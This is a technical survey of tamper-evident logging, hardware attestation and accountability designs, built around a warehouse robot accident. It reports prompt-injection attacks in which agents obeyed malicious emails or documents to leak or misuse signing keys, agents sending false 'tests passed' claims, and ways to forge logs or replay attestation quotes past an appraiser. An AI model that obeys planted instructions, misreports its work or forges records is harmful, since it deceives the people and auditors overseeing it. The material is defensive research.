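A companion technical report gives the formal proofs. They assume that keys and hashes are sound, that the network delivers a message if the sender repeats it often enough, and that each machine or at least one of its witnesses is honest. In the warehouse, the company and the maker have opposite interests, so each is a natural witness against the other. In the Florida crash, one company controlled both the car's software and the servers. Such a company can rebuild both chains together, including the links, so the join adds nothing unless an outside witness holds a head.

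PeerReview's witnesses also check a machine's behaviour by running its logged inputs through a reference copy of its software and comparing the outputs with the log. This works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. A planning agent that uses a hosted language model usually isn't deterministic. The ordinary control code on R17 might be, and a replay could then show whether that code turns an order for door 7 into a movement at door 9.

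The cost depends on how many witnesses each machine needs. If at most a fraction φ of N machines is dishonest, certainty takes about φN witnesses for each. Anyone who accepts a small probability P that some machine ends up with only dishonest witnesses can manage with

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

rounded up. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, a tenth of them dishonest, certainty takes 100 witnesses per robot. With a one-in-a-million risk, nine are enough. Haeberlen and colleagues found that the strict version suits systems of hundreds of machines, because its traffic grows with the square of their number.

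They also let machines discard old records, but recommend keeping them for at least several months. Proof already extracted stays valid after the records are discarded, but the records themselves would be gone if a lawsuit started three years after an accident.

### Timeline entanglement

Two services that distrust one another can also tie their logs together by swapping heads at intervals, for instance at every hundredth record, instead of with every message. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes this method. One service sends its signed head, with a proof that it extends the last head it sent. The other checks the proof, stores the head, and mixes it into its own next head. It then returns a receipt proving that it has done so.

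In the motivating example, a regulator accuses an accountant of using outdated figures. The client company that supplied the figures has since erased its records or no longer exists. If the accountant's own log recorded the heads of the client's log at the time, she can still show what she received and when. A robot owner whose supplier has gone bankrupt is in much the same position.

Entanglement proves the order of events, with some loss of precision. An event in R17's log maps to an interval in the cloud's log. The interval starts at the latest cloud record that R17 had provably absorbed before the event and ends at the first cloud record that absorbed a later head from R17. Maniatis and Baker describe the method as sound but not complete, meaning that it never proves a false order but cannot prove every true one. More frequent swaps narrow the intervals but require more computing. In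 their prototype, regular swaps among several hundred services used 2–8% of the capacity of an ordinary PC of the time.

For long logs they replaced the plain chain with a skip list, a chain with extra links that jump 2, 4, 8 or more records back. A proof that one head extends another in a log of a billion records then takes at most 20 kilobytes. Maniatis and Baker later showed, in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, that a dishonest log-keeper can deceive a verifier who remembers only the latest head by giving inconsistent values for the same old record in successive proofs. The verifier must also remember a short list of earlier heads, at most 14 for a log of 10,000 records.

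### R17's twelve minutes offline

The table gives the joined history of the accident in ten records, this time with a network failure. D1 to D5 are the five records from the previous section. Each record's time comes from the clock of the side that wrote it.

| Record | Time | Content | Head from the other log |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 14:02:07 | Command 4411: open door 7, expires 14:03:07 | d₀ |
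| D1 | 14:01:56 | Command 4411 received | c₁ |
| D2 | 14:01:58 | Connection lost, receipt not sent | – |
| D3 | 14:02:01 | Door 9 opened | – |
| D4 | 14:02:03 | Contact sensor triggered | – |
| D5 | 14:02:04 | Emergency stop | – |
| C2 | 14:02:37 | No receipt for 4411 after 30 seconds | – |
| D6 | 14:13:58 | Connection restored, log sent | – |
| C3 | 14:14:10 | R17's records D1 to D6 received and checked | d₆ |
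| D7 | 14:13:59 | Cloud's confirmation received | c₃ |

When the connection returns, the two sides reconcile their logs without merging them. R17 sends everything since d₀, the last head the cloud side holds, with its signature on d₆. The cloud side checks that the records form an unbroken chain from d₀ to d₆ and that D1 quotes c₁ correctly. It then writes C3 and sends its new records and signed head, which R17 checks in the same way. Neither side inserts a late record into an old position, since that would break its chain. R17 logs and refuses any command that expired in the meantime. If a check fails, both sides keep the conflicting records as evidence.

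The joined history narrows the dispute. The maker said R17 obeyed an order for door 9, but D1 has to contain the cloud's signed message, which is for door 7. A garbled message would have failed the signature check. An older queued order for door 9 would appear in R17's log with its own number, signature and expiry. Unless someone produces such an order, the most likely cause is a fault in R17's software or map, or a local instruction that bypassed the log.

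#### What the links and the clocks say about time

The hash links give only a partial order. C1 comes before D1, the D records follow one another, and D6 comes before C3. The links don't show whether C2 (the missing receipt) came before or after D3 (the opening of door 9), because no chain of hashes leads from one to the other. They do place the opening of door 9 between C1 and C3, an interval of just over twelve minutes by the cloud's clock.

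Clocks can narrow that interval if one trusts them. R17 wrote D1 after C1, yet its clock showed 14:01:56 when the cloud's had already reached 14:02:07, so R17's clock was at least 11 seconds slow. R17 wrote D6 before the cloud side wrote C3, so the lag was at most 12 seconds. If the lag stayed constant, door 9 opened at 14:02:12 or 14:02:13 by the cloud's clock, which explains why the robot appears to have moved six seconds before its order. But if R17 falsified its timestamps, D3 could show any time, and only the twelve-minute interval would be reliable.

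#### If the cloud deletes its command

Suppose instead that the cloud side did send an order for door 9, as command 4412, right after 4411, and the company later removed it. R17's log contains the order, the head c₂ that covers it, and the cloud's signature on both. The court's expert asks the company for a log that leads to c₂. The company cannot supply one without the deleted record. If it puts a different signed record in second place, the expert has two different signed records for the same position. Either result shows that the log was tampered with, and the company can then argue only that somebody else used its key.

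The deletion succeeds if R17's copy is also lost. If the robot had burned in the accident before it reconnected, nobody outside the company would have any trace of command 4412.

#### If someone restores R17 from a backup

Suppose a technician restores R17's disk at 14:20 from a copy made just after D2, and the robot starts writing a new D3. The cloud side already holds R17's signature on d₆, which the new chain cannot contain. The expert will find the conflict but cannot tell from it whether the technician was repairing the robot or hiding something. A sensible procedure therefore has every restored machine open a new log whose first record gives the old log's last known head and the reason for the restoration.

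The peer head also protects the robot. The next command from the cloud includes a head from R17's log that is missing from the restored log, so R17 can detect that it has lost records before it acts. Without this check, it might accept a replay of a command it has already carried out. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a design for messages between AI agents, addresses this risk by specifying replay rules that survive a restart and requiring all copies of a receiver to share one memory of what they have accepted.

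A restoration at 14:08 is much worse, because R17 is still offline and no one else has seen d₃, d₄ or d₅. R17 can write a harmless account of the night into its log, reconnect at 14:13:58 and pass every check, because the new chain extends d₀ and quotes c₁ correctly. Only something outside the disk could expose this, such as a counter in the signing hardware or a head that a neighbouring robot stored.

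#### If R17 keeps two histories

R17 might show the cloud one chain and the building's door controller another. Maniatis and Baker describe this attack on their own system, where a dishonest service can entangle one branch with one partner and a second branch with another without either partner noticing. PeerReview detects the attack by making every recipient forward the signed heads it receives to the sender's witnesses. A witness picks the heads with the lowest and highest numbers and demands all the records in between. An honest machine can always supply them, but R17 cannot, because no single chain runs through heads from both branches.

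A cloud service usually keeps its log on several servers, which agree on each entry through a protocol such as Raft. Raft tolerates servers that crash but not one that sends false messages, so the cloud's servers can also end up with conflicting logs and different heads. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) modifies Raft so that, if this happens, an auditor can identify at least one server responsible and prove that it was at fault. It needs far less storage than PeerReview, which keeps a signed transcript of every message.

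### The last message

Between 14:02:07 and 14:14:10, the cloud side had no proof that command 4411 had arrived. The command might have been lost, or R17 might have received it and lost the receipt. Adding more acknowledgements would not remove this uncertainty. If R17 has to confirm the command, the cloud side has to confirm that confirmation, and so on, so the last message is always unconfirmed. In the table, the last message is the cloud's confirmation to R17. D7 records its arrival, but the cloud side has no proof of D7.

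The gap does little harm for door 7, since R17 later produced D1. It would matter more if a supervisor had seen the worker in the doorway, the cloud side had sent "stop" at 14:02:12, and R17's log had no trace of it. The company could show a signed record of the order, but that would not prove that the message left the building. The company could also have written the record afterwards, since no one had countersigned it. The maker could reply that the network was down. Alternatively, R17 could have received the order in time, ignored it, and logged it at 14:14 as a new arrival. PeerReview would not catch this, because its rules let a machine clear itself of suspicion by accepting a delayed message when a witness presents it again.

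Haeberlen and colleagues accept that, on a network with unpredictable delays, an honest machine with a bad connection looks the same as a machine that ignores its messages, so a missing reply can justify suspicion but can't prove misconduct. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, has explored fair-exchange protocols for jointly signed log records, in which either each party gets the other's signature or neither does. Two parties can guarantee this over an unreliable link only with a third party that can complete or cancel the exchange, and R17 could not have reached one. Designers can, however, choose what the device does when messages stop arriving. If a robot stops after two seconds without receiving a message, it matters less what happened to a lost stop command.

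Joining the logs does not establish whether their entries are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its messages can all follow the protocol, so detecting the false reading requires outside information, such as data from nearby stations or a satellite image.

### Links inside the robot and in the network card

On R17, the order passes through several programs before a motor turns. Many robots, including warehouse robots, connect these programs with ROS 2, a software framework in which one program publishes messages on a named channel and others subscribe to it. Its security extension authenticates the programs and encrypts their messages. According to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), this protection begins only when a message enters the communication software and does not show that the data match the robot's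 physical state. It also leaves no evidence for later, so if the navigation program publishes "door 7" and the arm's controller acts on "door 9", the two programs' suppliers can blame each other.

The Accountable Data Logging Protocol, which *Towards Explainability Robotics Performance Analysis* credits to Yoon and Shao (2019), applies the two-sided exchange at this level. The publisher signs the data, the subscriber signs for what it received, and both report the transfer to the log. If a supplier omits or alters an entry, the other side's signature is evidence against it. The protocol has run on a miniature self-driving car. Its designers called the performance overhead moderate, whereas *Towards Explainability Robotics Performance Analysis* interprets the results as a loss of performance. Two signatures help only if two parties hold the keys, so the method is less useful for a robot whose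 maker wrote all the software than for one assembled from several suppliers' parts. *AccountNet* addresses the case in which data pass between different parties and those parties have reason to make the evidence unprovable.

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) moves signing from untrusted host software into the network card. A small circuit on the card adds a counter value and the card's identity to each outgoing message, then computes a MAC over all three. The counter rises with each message and never goes back. The receiving card recomputes the MAC and accepts the message only if the MAC matches and the counter has the next expected value. Software that has taken over the host can still send false statements, but it cannot give two different messages the same number, or drop or reorder messages unnoticed.

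The researchers formally verified the card's protocols and rebuilt four systems on the card, including PeerReview. These versions had up to six times the throughput of versions that ran in protected areas of ordinary processors.

A MAC is normally convincing only to those who share the key. TNIC addresses this by keeping the keys inside the network cards, where the host's software cannot read them. A court would therefore have to trust the cards and their manufacturer, and an expert would need access to a card that holds the right key. The design also assumes that the card's physical package is secure. Because it targets fast data-centre networks with programmable cards, it could strengthen the cloud's end of the join. The robot's end needs different hardware, because R17 uses a wireless link and its owner can easily open it.

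### Designs from 2026 for records with several writers

Several recent designs extend these ideas to AI agents, though none of the papers reports a test over a real link between a cloud and a device.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is designed for language models that command fleets of machines, which is the closest match to the warehouse. Each message is a tuple m = (a, π, C, φ, σ) of its author, its content, its citations, the effect the author commits to, and the signature. The citations are hashes of the earlier messages that the author is acting on, so they are more specific than a peer head, which shows only what the sender had seen. A shared recorder stores the messages with delivery receipts and regularly seals them under a Merkle root. A message is suspect if it fails a check and missing if others cite it but nobody can produce it.

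In R17's case, command 4411 commits the cloud side to the effect "door 7 open". Door 7 never opened, so Audita would drop the command from the list of causes before assigning blame. It then grades the remaining causes by responsibility. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the injury, each command's author gets a responsibility of one half. Missing records widen the range of possible grades, so a company cannot fully clear itself by deleting evidence.

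Du and Chen also found a weakness that applies to every cross-reference. A citation is an admission by the agent that wrote it and can't be held against any other agent. A malicious agent can adopt the rule "if the victim sends a message, do harm and cite it". The victim's message then becomes a real cause of the harm, every signature is valid, and a replay confirms the connection. Audita therefore treats an agent as culpable only if the agent's own signed conduct also broke a duty registered beforehand. Similarly, a link from D3 to command 4411 would show that R17 had seen the command, but not that the command made it open door 9.

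Audita's guarantees assume that the system can be rerun exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that no one steals a key. R17 cannot reach the shared recorder while it is offline, so it still needs its own chain for those minutes. Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, where it cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third of the baseline's. They also tested it on a benchmark of incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents.

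For disputes between organisations, *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) bundles the evidence for each message so that an outsider can check it without access to anyone's servers. A bundle can include the sender's signature, proof that the message is in the log, a witness's countersignature, proof that the log has only grown, the sender's authority to act, and the receiver's receipt. A policy fixed in advance determines which of these a claim requires. The verifier accepts only a receipt signed by the receiver as proof of receipt, not a successful transmission or an entry in the sender's log. Under such a policy, the bundle for command 4411 would fail as proof of receipt at 14:10 and could pass after 14:14.

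The prototype handled 1,200 valid bundles from 300 synthetic healthcare workflows and rejected all 17 faulty cases in its diagnostic suite. The log and witness keys were separate but under the same administration, so the trial did not test whether witnesses are independent in practice.

Ghosh's proof-carrying messages address a different problem, whether the receiver should believe a message's claims. An agent that reports "the tests passed" must attach records from a log that it cannot write to, kept by a signing service outside its control. The receiver checks these records offline and accepts the claim as proven only if they establish it. A claim that the records contradict counts as failed, and one supported only by the agent's word counts as unproven. In a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of which were lies, the protocol accepted ten of the lies. Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages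 between agents, accepted all 712.

All ten errors involved stale evidence. In each, a test had passed and then failed after the code changed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. The benchmark used real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals, but no robots. The equivalent for a robot would be citing a valid sensor record that the doorway was clear, taken just before the worker stepped into it. A long offline period makes such errors more likely. The protocol also cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. The scheme depends on the signing service, which in R17's case either the company or the maker would have to run.

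*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes a single evidence record that ties each decision to what the network, identity, endpoint and data controls then did about it. Only the core that makes the decisions has been built and measured. Among the older designs, the closest to a robot trial was the one with a miniature car. The closest to a long-distance trial was the modified Raft, which Tang and colleagues ran between servers in a wide-area test of digital-currency software. A trial of the full exchange would need a robot, a long-distance network and a deliberate twelve-minute outage.

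## Signing hardware: what it proves, and laboratory attacks on it

The joined history of the accident depends on the assumption that only R17 can sign as R17. If R17's private key is stored in an ordinary file, any program that can read the file can copy the key, and a valid signature then shows only that the signer had a copy. AI agents make this theft easier because they often have permission to read nearby files and may follow instructions hidden in text they were only supposed to process. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, lost private keys to a single malicious email in under five minutes.

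Signing hardware has no such file, because the chip generates the key pair itself and releases only the public half. An intruder in R17's software can use the key during the intrusion but cannot copy it, so the forging stops once a technician removes the intruder. An intruder who had copied a key file could keep forging for years.

### A counter that only goes up

Some signing hardware also has a counter that software can raise but never lower. The counter exposes a forgery that hashes and signatures miss. In this forgery, somebody restores R17's disk at 14:08 from a copy made just after record D2, and the robot, still offline, writes a harmless account of the outage.

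If R17 signs each new head together with the counter's current value and then raises the counter by one, records D1 to D5 carry the values 1 to 5 and the counter stands at 6. Restoring the disk does not reset the chip's counter, so the rewritten D3 carries a 6. The court's expert sees the values jump from 2 to 6 and can conclude that records are missing, but not what they contained. If someone instead deletes D3 to D5, the last record carries a 2 while the chip's counter reads 6. The expert can make this comparison only if the chip survived the accident.

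On most chips, signing and raising the counter are separate steps, so an intruder who already controls R17's software can sign two different heads at the same counter value. TNIC's network card avoids this by doing both in one operation. The counter's memory wears out after a limited number of writes, so a busy robot may have to raise the counter once per checkpoint instead of once per record.

### Measured boot and the TPM quote

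A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that follows a common industry specification. Some processors provide the same functions in firmware instead of a separate chip. Besides holding keys, a TPM has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), which summarise the software that the machine has started. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them:

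PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

Here ‖ joins two values end to end, and the measurement is the hash of a piece of software. The register works like the hash chain in R17's log, except that the chip keeps only the newest value.

Measured boot fills the registers, and a quote reports them:

1. R17 powers on, and the TPM resets the registers.
2. The first piece of built-in firmware hashes the next piece, extends a register with that hash, and only then starts the next piece.
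3. Each piece does the same for its successor, up to the operating system. The maker can continue the sequence with the navigation program and its map.
4. Someone who wants to know R17's state sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce.
5. The TPM hashes the chosen registers together and signs the result along with the nonce. This signed statement is the quote.

If an intruder has replaced the navigation program, the false program's hash went into a register before the program ran. The program can extend the register further, but to restore the approved value it would have to find an input that yields a chosen hash. A restart clears the register and then measures everything again. The whole sequence depends on the first piece of firmware, which nothing measures.

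The requester puts the nonce in a field called the qualifying data, which the signature covers. Without the nonce, an intruder could save a quote from the day before the break-in and present it a week later. RFC 9334, an attestation architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, also allows freshness to be checked with either timestamps from synchronised clocks or epoch identifiers, which are values that a trusted party sends to many devices at intervals.

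R17 could not receive a fresh value from the cloud during its twelve minutes offline, but it could include the last one it had, the cloud's signature on c₁, in its quotes. That would prove that R17 made the quotes after the cloud side signed command 4411, and the cloud's receipt at 14:14:10 would show that they were made no later than that. A TPM also includes a running clock and a count of restarts in every quote, which helps date the quotes within that interval.

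Two more keys connect the quote to a physical chip. An attestation key signs the quote, and the TPM restricts this key so that software cannot use it to sign a fake quote. An endorsement key, which the chip's manufacturer certifies, identifies the chip and helps a certification authority confirm that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM. The court's expert can then follow the certificates from the quote to the manufacturer.

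A register's final value is only a hash, so the machine also keeps a list of everything it measured, and the expert recomputes the value from this list. Since November 2024, Intel has offered a service that checks such lists along with quotes from both physical TPMs and the virtual ones in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The list shows what the machine loaded, but not what happened to a program in memory afterwards.

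### Which hardware suits which side

| Hardware | What it is | What it can attest | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | A separate chip or firmware in the processor, with keys, registers and counters | The software the machine started | The main computer of a robot or vehicle, and ordinary servers |
| Secure element | A small tamper-resistant chip, like the one in a bank card | Usually its own identity and keys, not the state of the main computer | Sensors, locks, home hubs and other small devices |
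| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | A walled-off area of the main processor that runs whole programs in encrypted memory | The program inside the area | Mainly the cloud side, where it can hold the logging program itself |
| Cloud hardware security module (HSM) | A hardened device in a data centre that customers rent | That a key was made in the module and cannot leave it | The cloud log's signing key, and the certification authority's key |

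A sensible combination for R17 would be a TPM in the robot and, in the cloud, a TEE to run the logging program and an HSM to hold the key that signs the log. The TPM is useful because the dispute may depend on which software the robot ran and whether somebody restored its disk. The HSM is of little use for the robot's own records because R17 cannot reach it while offline.

### Who judges the quote

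RFC 9334 divides attestation among several roles. R17 is the attester, which produces the evidence. The chip's manufacturer is the endorser, which vouches for the chip's keys. A reference-value provider, normally the robot's maker, lists the approved register values. A Verifier compares the quote with these values and issues a result, which the relying party, such as an insurer or a court, uses to reach a decision. (The word "appraiser" will stand for this Verifier here, to keep it apart from the auditor or court expert who checks a log.)

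The separation keeps the machine under examination from checking itself. One conflict of interest remains in the dispute over door 9, because the maker is a party to the case and also supplies the approved values. If the maker shipped a map with doors 7 and 9 swapped, the faulty map's hash is on the approved list and R17 passes. The maker could also add a value to the list after the accident. Depositing the list with a witness before the robot leaves the factory would prevent that, but a robot with the faulty map would still pass.

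### Sokolov's experiment: a record inside a quote

Nothing yet connects a quote, which describes a machine, to a log entry, which describes an action. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes a way to connect them for AI agents. It starts from a signed record of an action, its authorisation, its inputs and tool calls, and its outcome. The software whose integrity is in question supplies every field in that record, so an operator who replaces an audited model with another one, or disables a safety filter, still gets a record that verifies.

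Sokolov proposes putting the hash of the outcome, together with the appraiser's nonce, into the quote's qualifying data. The TPM's signature then covers the record, the machine's state and the nonce. If anyone later changes the outcome, the record no longer matches the quote. Sokolov acknowledges that the technique is older, and Intel's processors have a field for the same purpose. The new part is its application to agents' action records, with a simple set of verdicts that a reviewer without technical training can use.

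Each verdict has two parts. The log and the operator's policy show whether an action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The quote shows whether the platform is attested (it matches the approved state), contested (it differs) or expired (the evidence is stale). The most interesting of the nine combinations is "authorised, contested", where the action appears authorised in the log but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

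Sokolov tested the platform part on one workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. A simulated boot filled registers 0 to 3, and register 3 held a stand-in for the hash of the AI model. A short script acted as the appraiser and checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Used the approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
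| B | Put a different value into register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested: the signature was valid but the registers differed |
| C | Replayed the quote from case A against a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Presented a different outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected before any platform verdict |

All four results came out as designed, and Sokolov lists five caveats:

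- The TPM was emulated, so the test supports no conclusion about real hardware.
- The script did not check the manufacturer's endorsements or produce results in the format that a full appraiser would.
- The action record was synthetic.
- The match between his verdicts and the terms in draft internet standards was provisional.
- Each verdict got one test. Case C covered a replayed nonce but no lapsed certificate, and case B changed a stand-in value instead of measuring a real model.

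The experiment used one run per case and inputs chosen in advance, so it shows that the parts work together but provides little evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker. Sokolov also observes that not every deployment measures its model file today, and without that measurement a quote cannot reveal a swapped model. Even with the measurement, rerunning a language model usually doesn't reproduce the same output, so the quote ties an outcome to a machine's state without proving that this model would produce that outcome again.

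In the forged-outcome case, the forger alters the outcome after the TPM has signed. If the agent's software had supplied the false outcome before the quote, the hash would match, the nonce would be fresh, the registers would be correct, and the verdict would be "attested".

### A missing freshness check in Project Veraison

Sokolov then replaced his script with Project Veraison, an open-source appraiser that follows the RFC 9334 architecture. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected both a quote with a different outcome and one with a single altered byte. But it also accepted the replayed quote, which the script had rejected.

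Veraison checks each kind of evidence with a separate module, called a scheme. The TPM scheme that Sokolov used checks the signature and compares the registers with the approved values, but it never reads the nonce inside the quote. Veraison copies the nonce it issued for the session into the final result, so a reader could easily mistake that nonce for proof that the quote is fresh.

Anyone who captured one good quote from R17 could therefore present it after changing the robot's software, and Veraison would approve it as long as the key and the approved values stayed the same. Sokolov also read the source code of four other schemes but did not run them. The other TPM scheme has the same omission, while the three for other kinds of hardware compare the nonce properly.

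Sokolov's repair adds one line that makes the quote's nonce available and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both, Veraison approved a quote in its own session and rejected the identical bytes in a later one. Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. A contributor submitted a change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. The change includes the added line and tests for replay, but not the comparison policy. This experiment also used an emulated TPM, but real hardware would not have changed the result, because the check was missing from the appraiser's code.

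In this version Sokolov put the outcome's hash into a register and used the qualifying data for the nonce. The approved register value therefore depends on the outcome, and an appraiser would have to compute a new one for every record. For a robot that writes thousands of records a night, it is more practical to put the log's head into the qualifying data, because one quote covers every record up to that head.

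### TRACE and the companies behind it

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification meant to give such records a common format. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a developer preview that may still change in incompatible ways. Each record is one signed document, and its main fields leave different questions unanswered.

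| Field | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights | Whether the model's decision was sound |
| Runtime | The type of hardware and a measurement of the software | What happened in memory after the measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them | Whether the rules were adequate |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls and their number | The calls themselves, which somebody must keep, and any that took another route |
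| Appraisal | The verdict on the hardware evidence and who gave it | Whether the appraiser is independent |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public append-only log | Records that nobody registered |

The record also includes the agent's name, a classification of the data it handled and details of how its software was built. The package's sample entry includes a hash of the weights of a commercial Claude model. A company that uses such a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it would have to rely on the provider for the hash.

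In the warehouse, TRACE could cover the planning agent but not the robot R17, because version 0.1 supports only Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 processor, which are all made for servers. A TRACE record might show that the planning agent ran under a rule against opening door 9, but evidence that the door opened would still come from the robot's own log.

The backers have a commercial interest in hardware attestation becoming a requirement. OPAQUE sells confidential computing (computation inside TEEs). AMD and Intel make processors with the necessary features, and Microsoft rents out servers that use these processors. The Technology Innovation Institute (2026) belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council and intends to serve as the reference environment for "sovereign" AI, which governments or companies run under their own control. It also contributes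 signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

The Linux Foundation (2026) describes its role as vendor-neutral governance and reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks. Such counts include automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many companies use the software. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

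OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, told the magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." The project's documentation makes narrower claims. According to the summary by Mboizi (2026) in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, TRACE does not record a model's internal reasoning or protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from how a chip behaves. Mboizi adds that a record does not prove a decision was correct, safe or lawful.

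### A sound chip will sign a false record

A signing chip signs whatever hash the software on R17 submits, and it has no sensor at door 9 to check the record against. An intruder's false record, "door 7 opened", therefore gets a signature as valid as one on a true record. A better chip does not remove this limit, which is the most important one on what signing hardware proves.

Measured boot makes an intruder's work harder because replacing a program changes the registers, but exploiting a flaw in an approved program while it is running leaves them unchanged. A design can move the logging program into a TEE, out of the agent's reach, but the logging program still depends on data from other software and sensors. That data can be wrong even without an intruder, for example when a map is faulty.

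Sambrook and Sovio, at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, examine the same weakness in agents that sign documents and software changes. Once an agent has a valid session with the chip, the chip cannot distinguish a request the owner intended from one caused by a malicious document. In their main remedy, the owner registers the hash of the exact document to be signed before the agent reads anything from outside, using a function the agent cannot call. A program between the agent and the chip then blocks requests to sign anything else.

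The test used three language models that tend to obey planted instructions. Without the protective layers, 26 of 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded, and with them none did. In 108 of the unprotected trials, the key was behind a hardware-style interface, but the attacker still obtained a false signature in 18 of them. The other 36 trials tried to steal a key from an ordinary file, and eight succeeded. Hardware therefore prevented theft of the key but not its misuse. All 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted went through.

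The main tests used software that emulates a hardware keystore. The researchers also ran their functional tests, though not the attacks, on a physical TPM. The lack of attack tests on the TPM matters little for the document check, because that check happens before a request reaches the chip.

The remedy is weaker when the owner cannot name the document in advance. The system then asks a person to approve each signature. Sambrook and Sovio also tried a second language model as a judge, and it blocked substitute documents with unrelated names. When they substituted "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" for "contract.txt", the judge blocked it in none of 60 trials. They therefore treat the judge as a way to reduce approval requests and do not rely on it for security.

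In the warehouse, a supervisor could register the hash of "R17, open door 7" before the planning agent reads its messages. The cloud side's key could then not be used to sign an order for door 9. This works only for content that somebody can decide beforehand, such as a command, and not for the robot's report of what happened. The proposal also assumes that the operating system's core has not been compromised, because an intruder who controls it could bypass the checks and request signatures directly from the chip.

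### Attacks that extract keys

The discussion so far assumes that the signing key stays inside the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys in the laboratory, mostly by observing the hardware or disturbing it while it works.

TPM-Fail (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the time two kinds of TPM took to sign varied slightly with secret numbers, and calculated the private key from many such timings. EUCLEAK (Thomas Roche, NinjaLab, 2024) recovered a key from the electromagnetic signals of an Infineon security chip and traced the weakness to a software library that had passed about 80 high-level security certifications over 14 years. The faulTPM attack (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) got past the protection of the firmware TPM in AMD processors by briefly disturbing their supply voltage.

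Three attacks from 2025 target TEEs on servers. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can see those values repeat by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail use the repetition to work out keys. Battering RAM also redirects memory traffic, so that the attacker can replay or change protected data. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's server processors adopted this form of encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and gave up protection against altered and replayed data in exchange.

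| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip | Software on the machine; in one test, a fast network | An ordinary computer | Intel TPM keys in 4 to 20 minutes; over the network, a server's key in 5 hours |
| faulTPM | AMD's firmware TPM | Two to three hours with the opened machine | About $200 | Everything the TPM stored, including its keys |
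| EUCLEAK | Infineon chips, tested in a YubiKey login device | A few minutes with the opened device, then offline computation | About $11,000 | A private signing key |
| WireTap | Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | The server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Under $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestations |
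| TEE.fail | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory | The memory slots, plus control of the operating system's core | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation credential from a fully updated machine; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The figures for WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and those for Battering RAM from Keysight (2025). KU Leuven, the researchers' university, also puts the cost of the Battering RAM module below 50 euros. The TEE.fail team built its equipment from second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

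#### How the vendors replied

Vendors fixed the flaws that could be corrected in software. After TPM-Fail, Intel issued new firmware and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip. After EUCLEAK, Infineon prepared a corrected library. Yubico, which makes the login device tested in EUCLEAK, replaced Infineon's library in new products, but owners of older devices cannot update them. In response to faulTPM, AMD said that physical attacks typically fall outside what its processor protections cover, and that it was working on hardware defences for future products.

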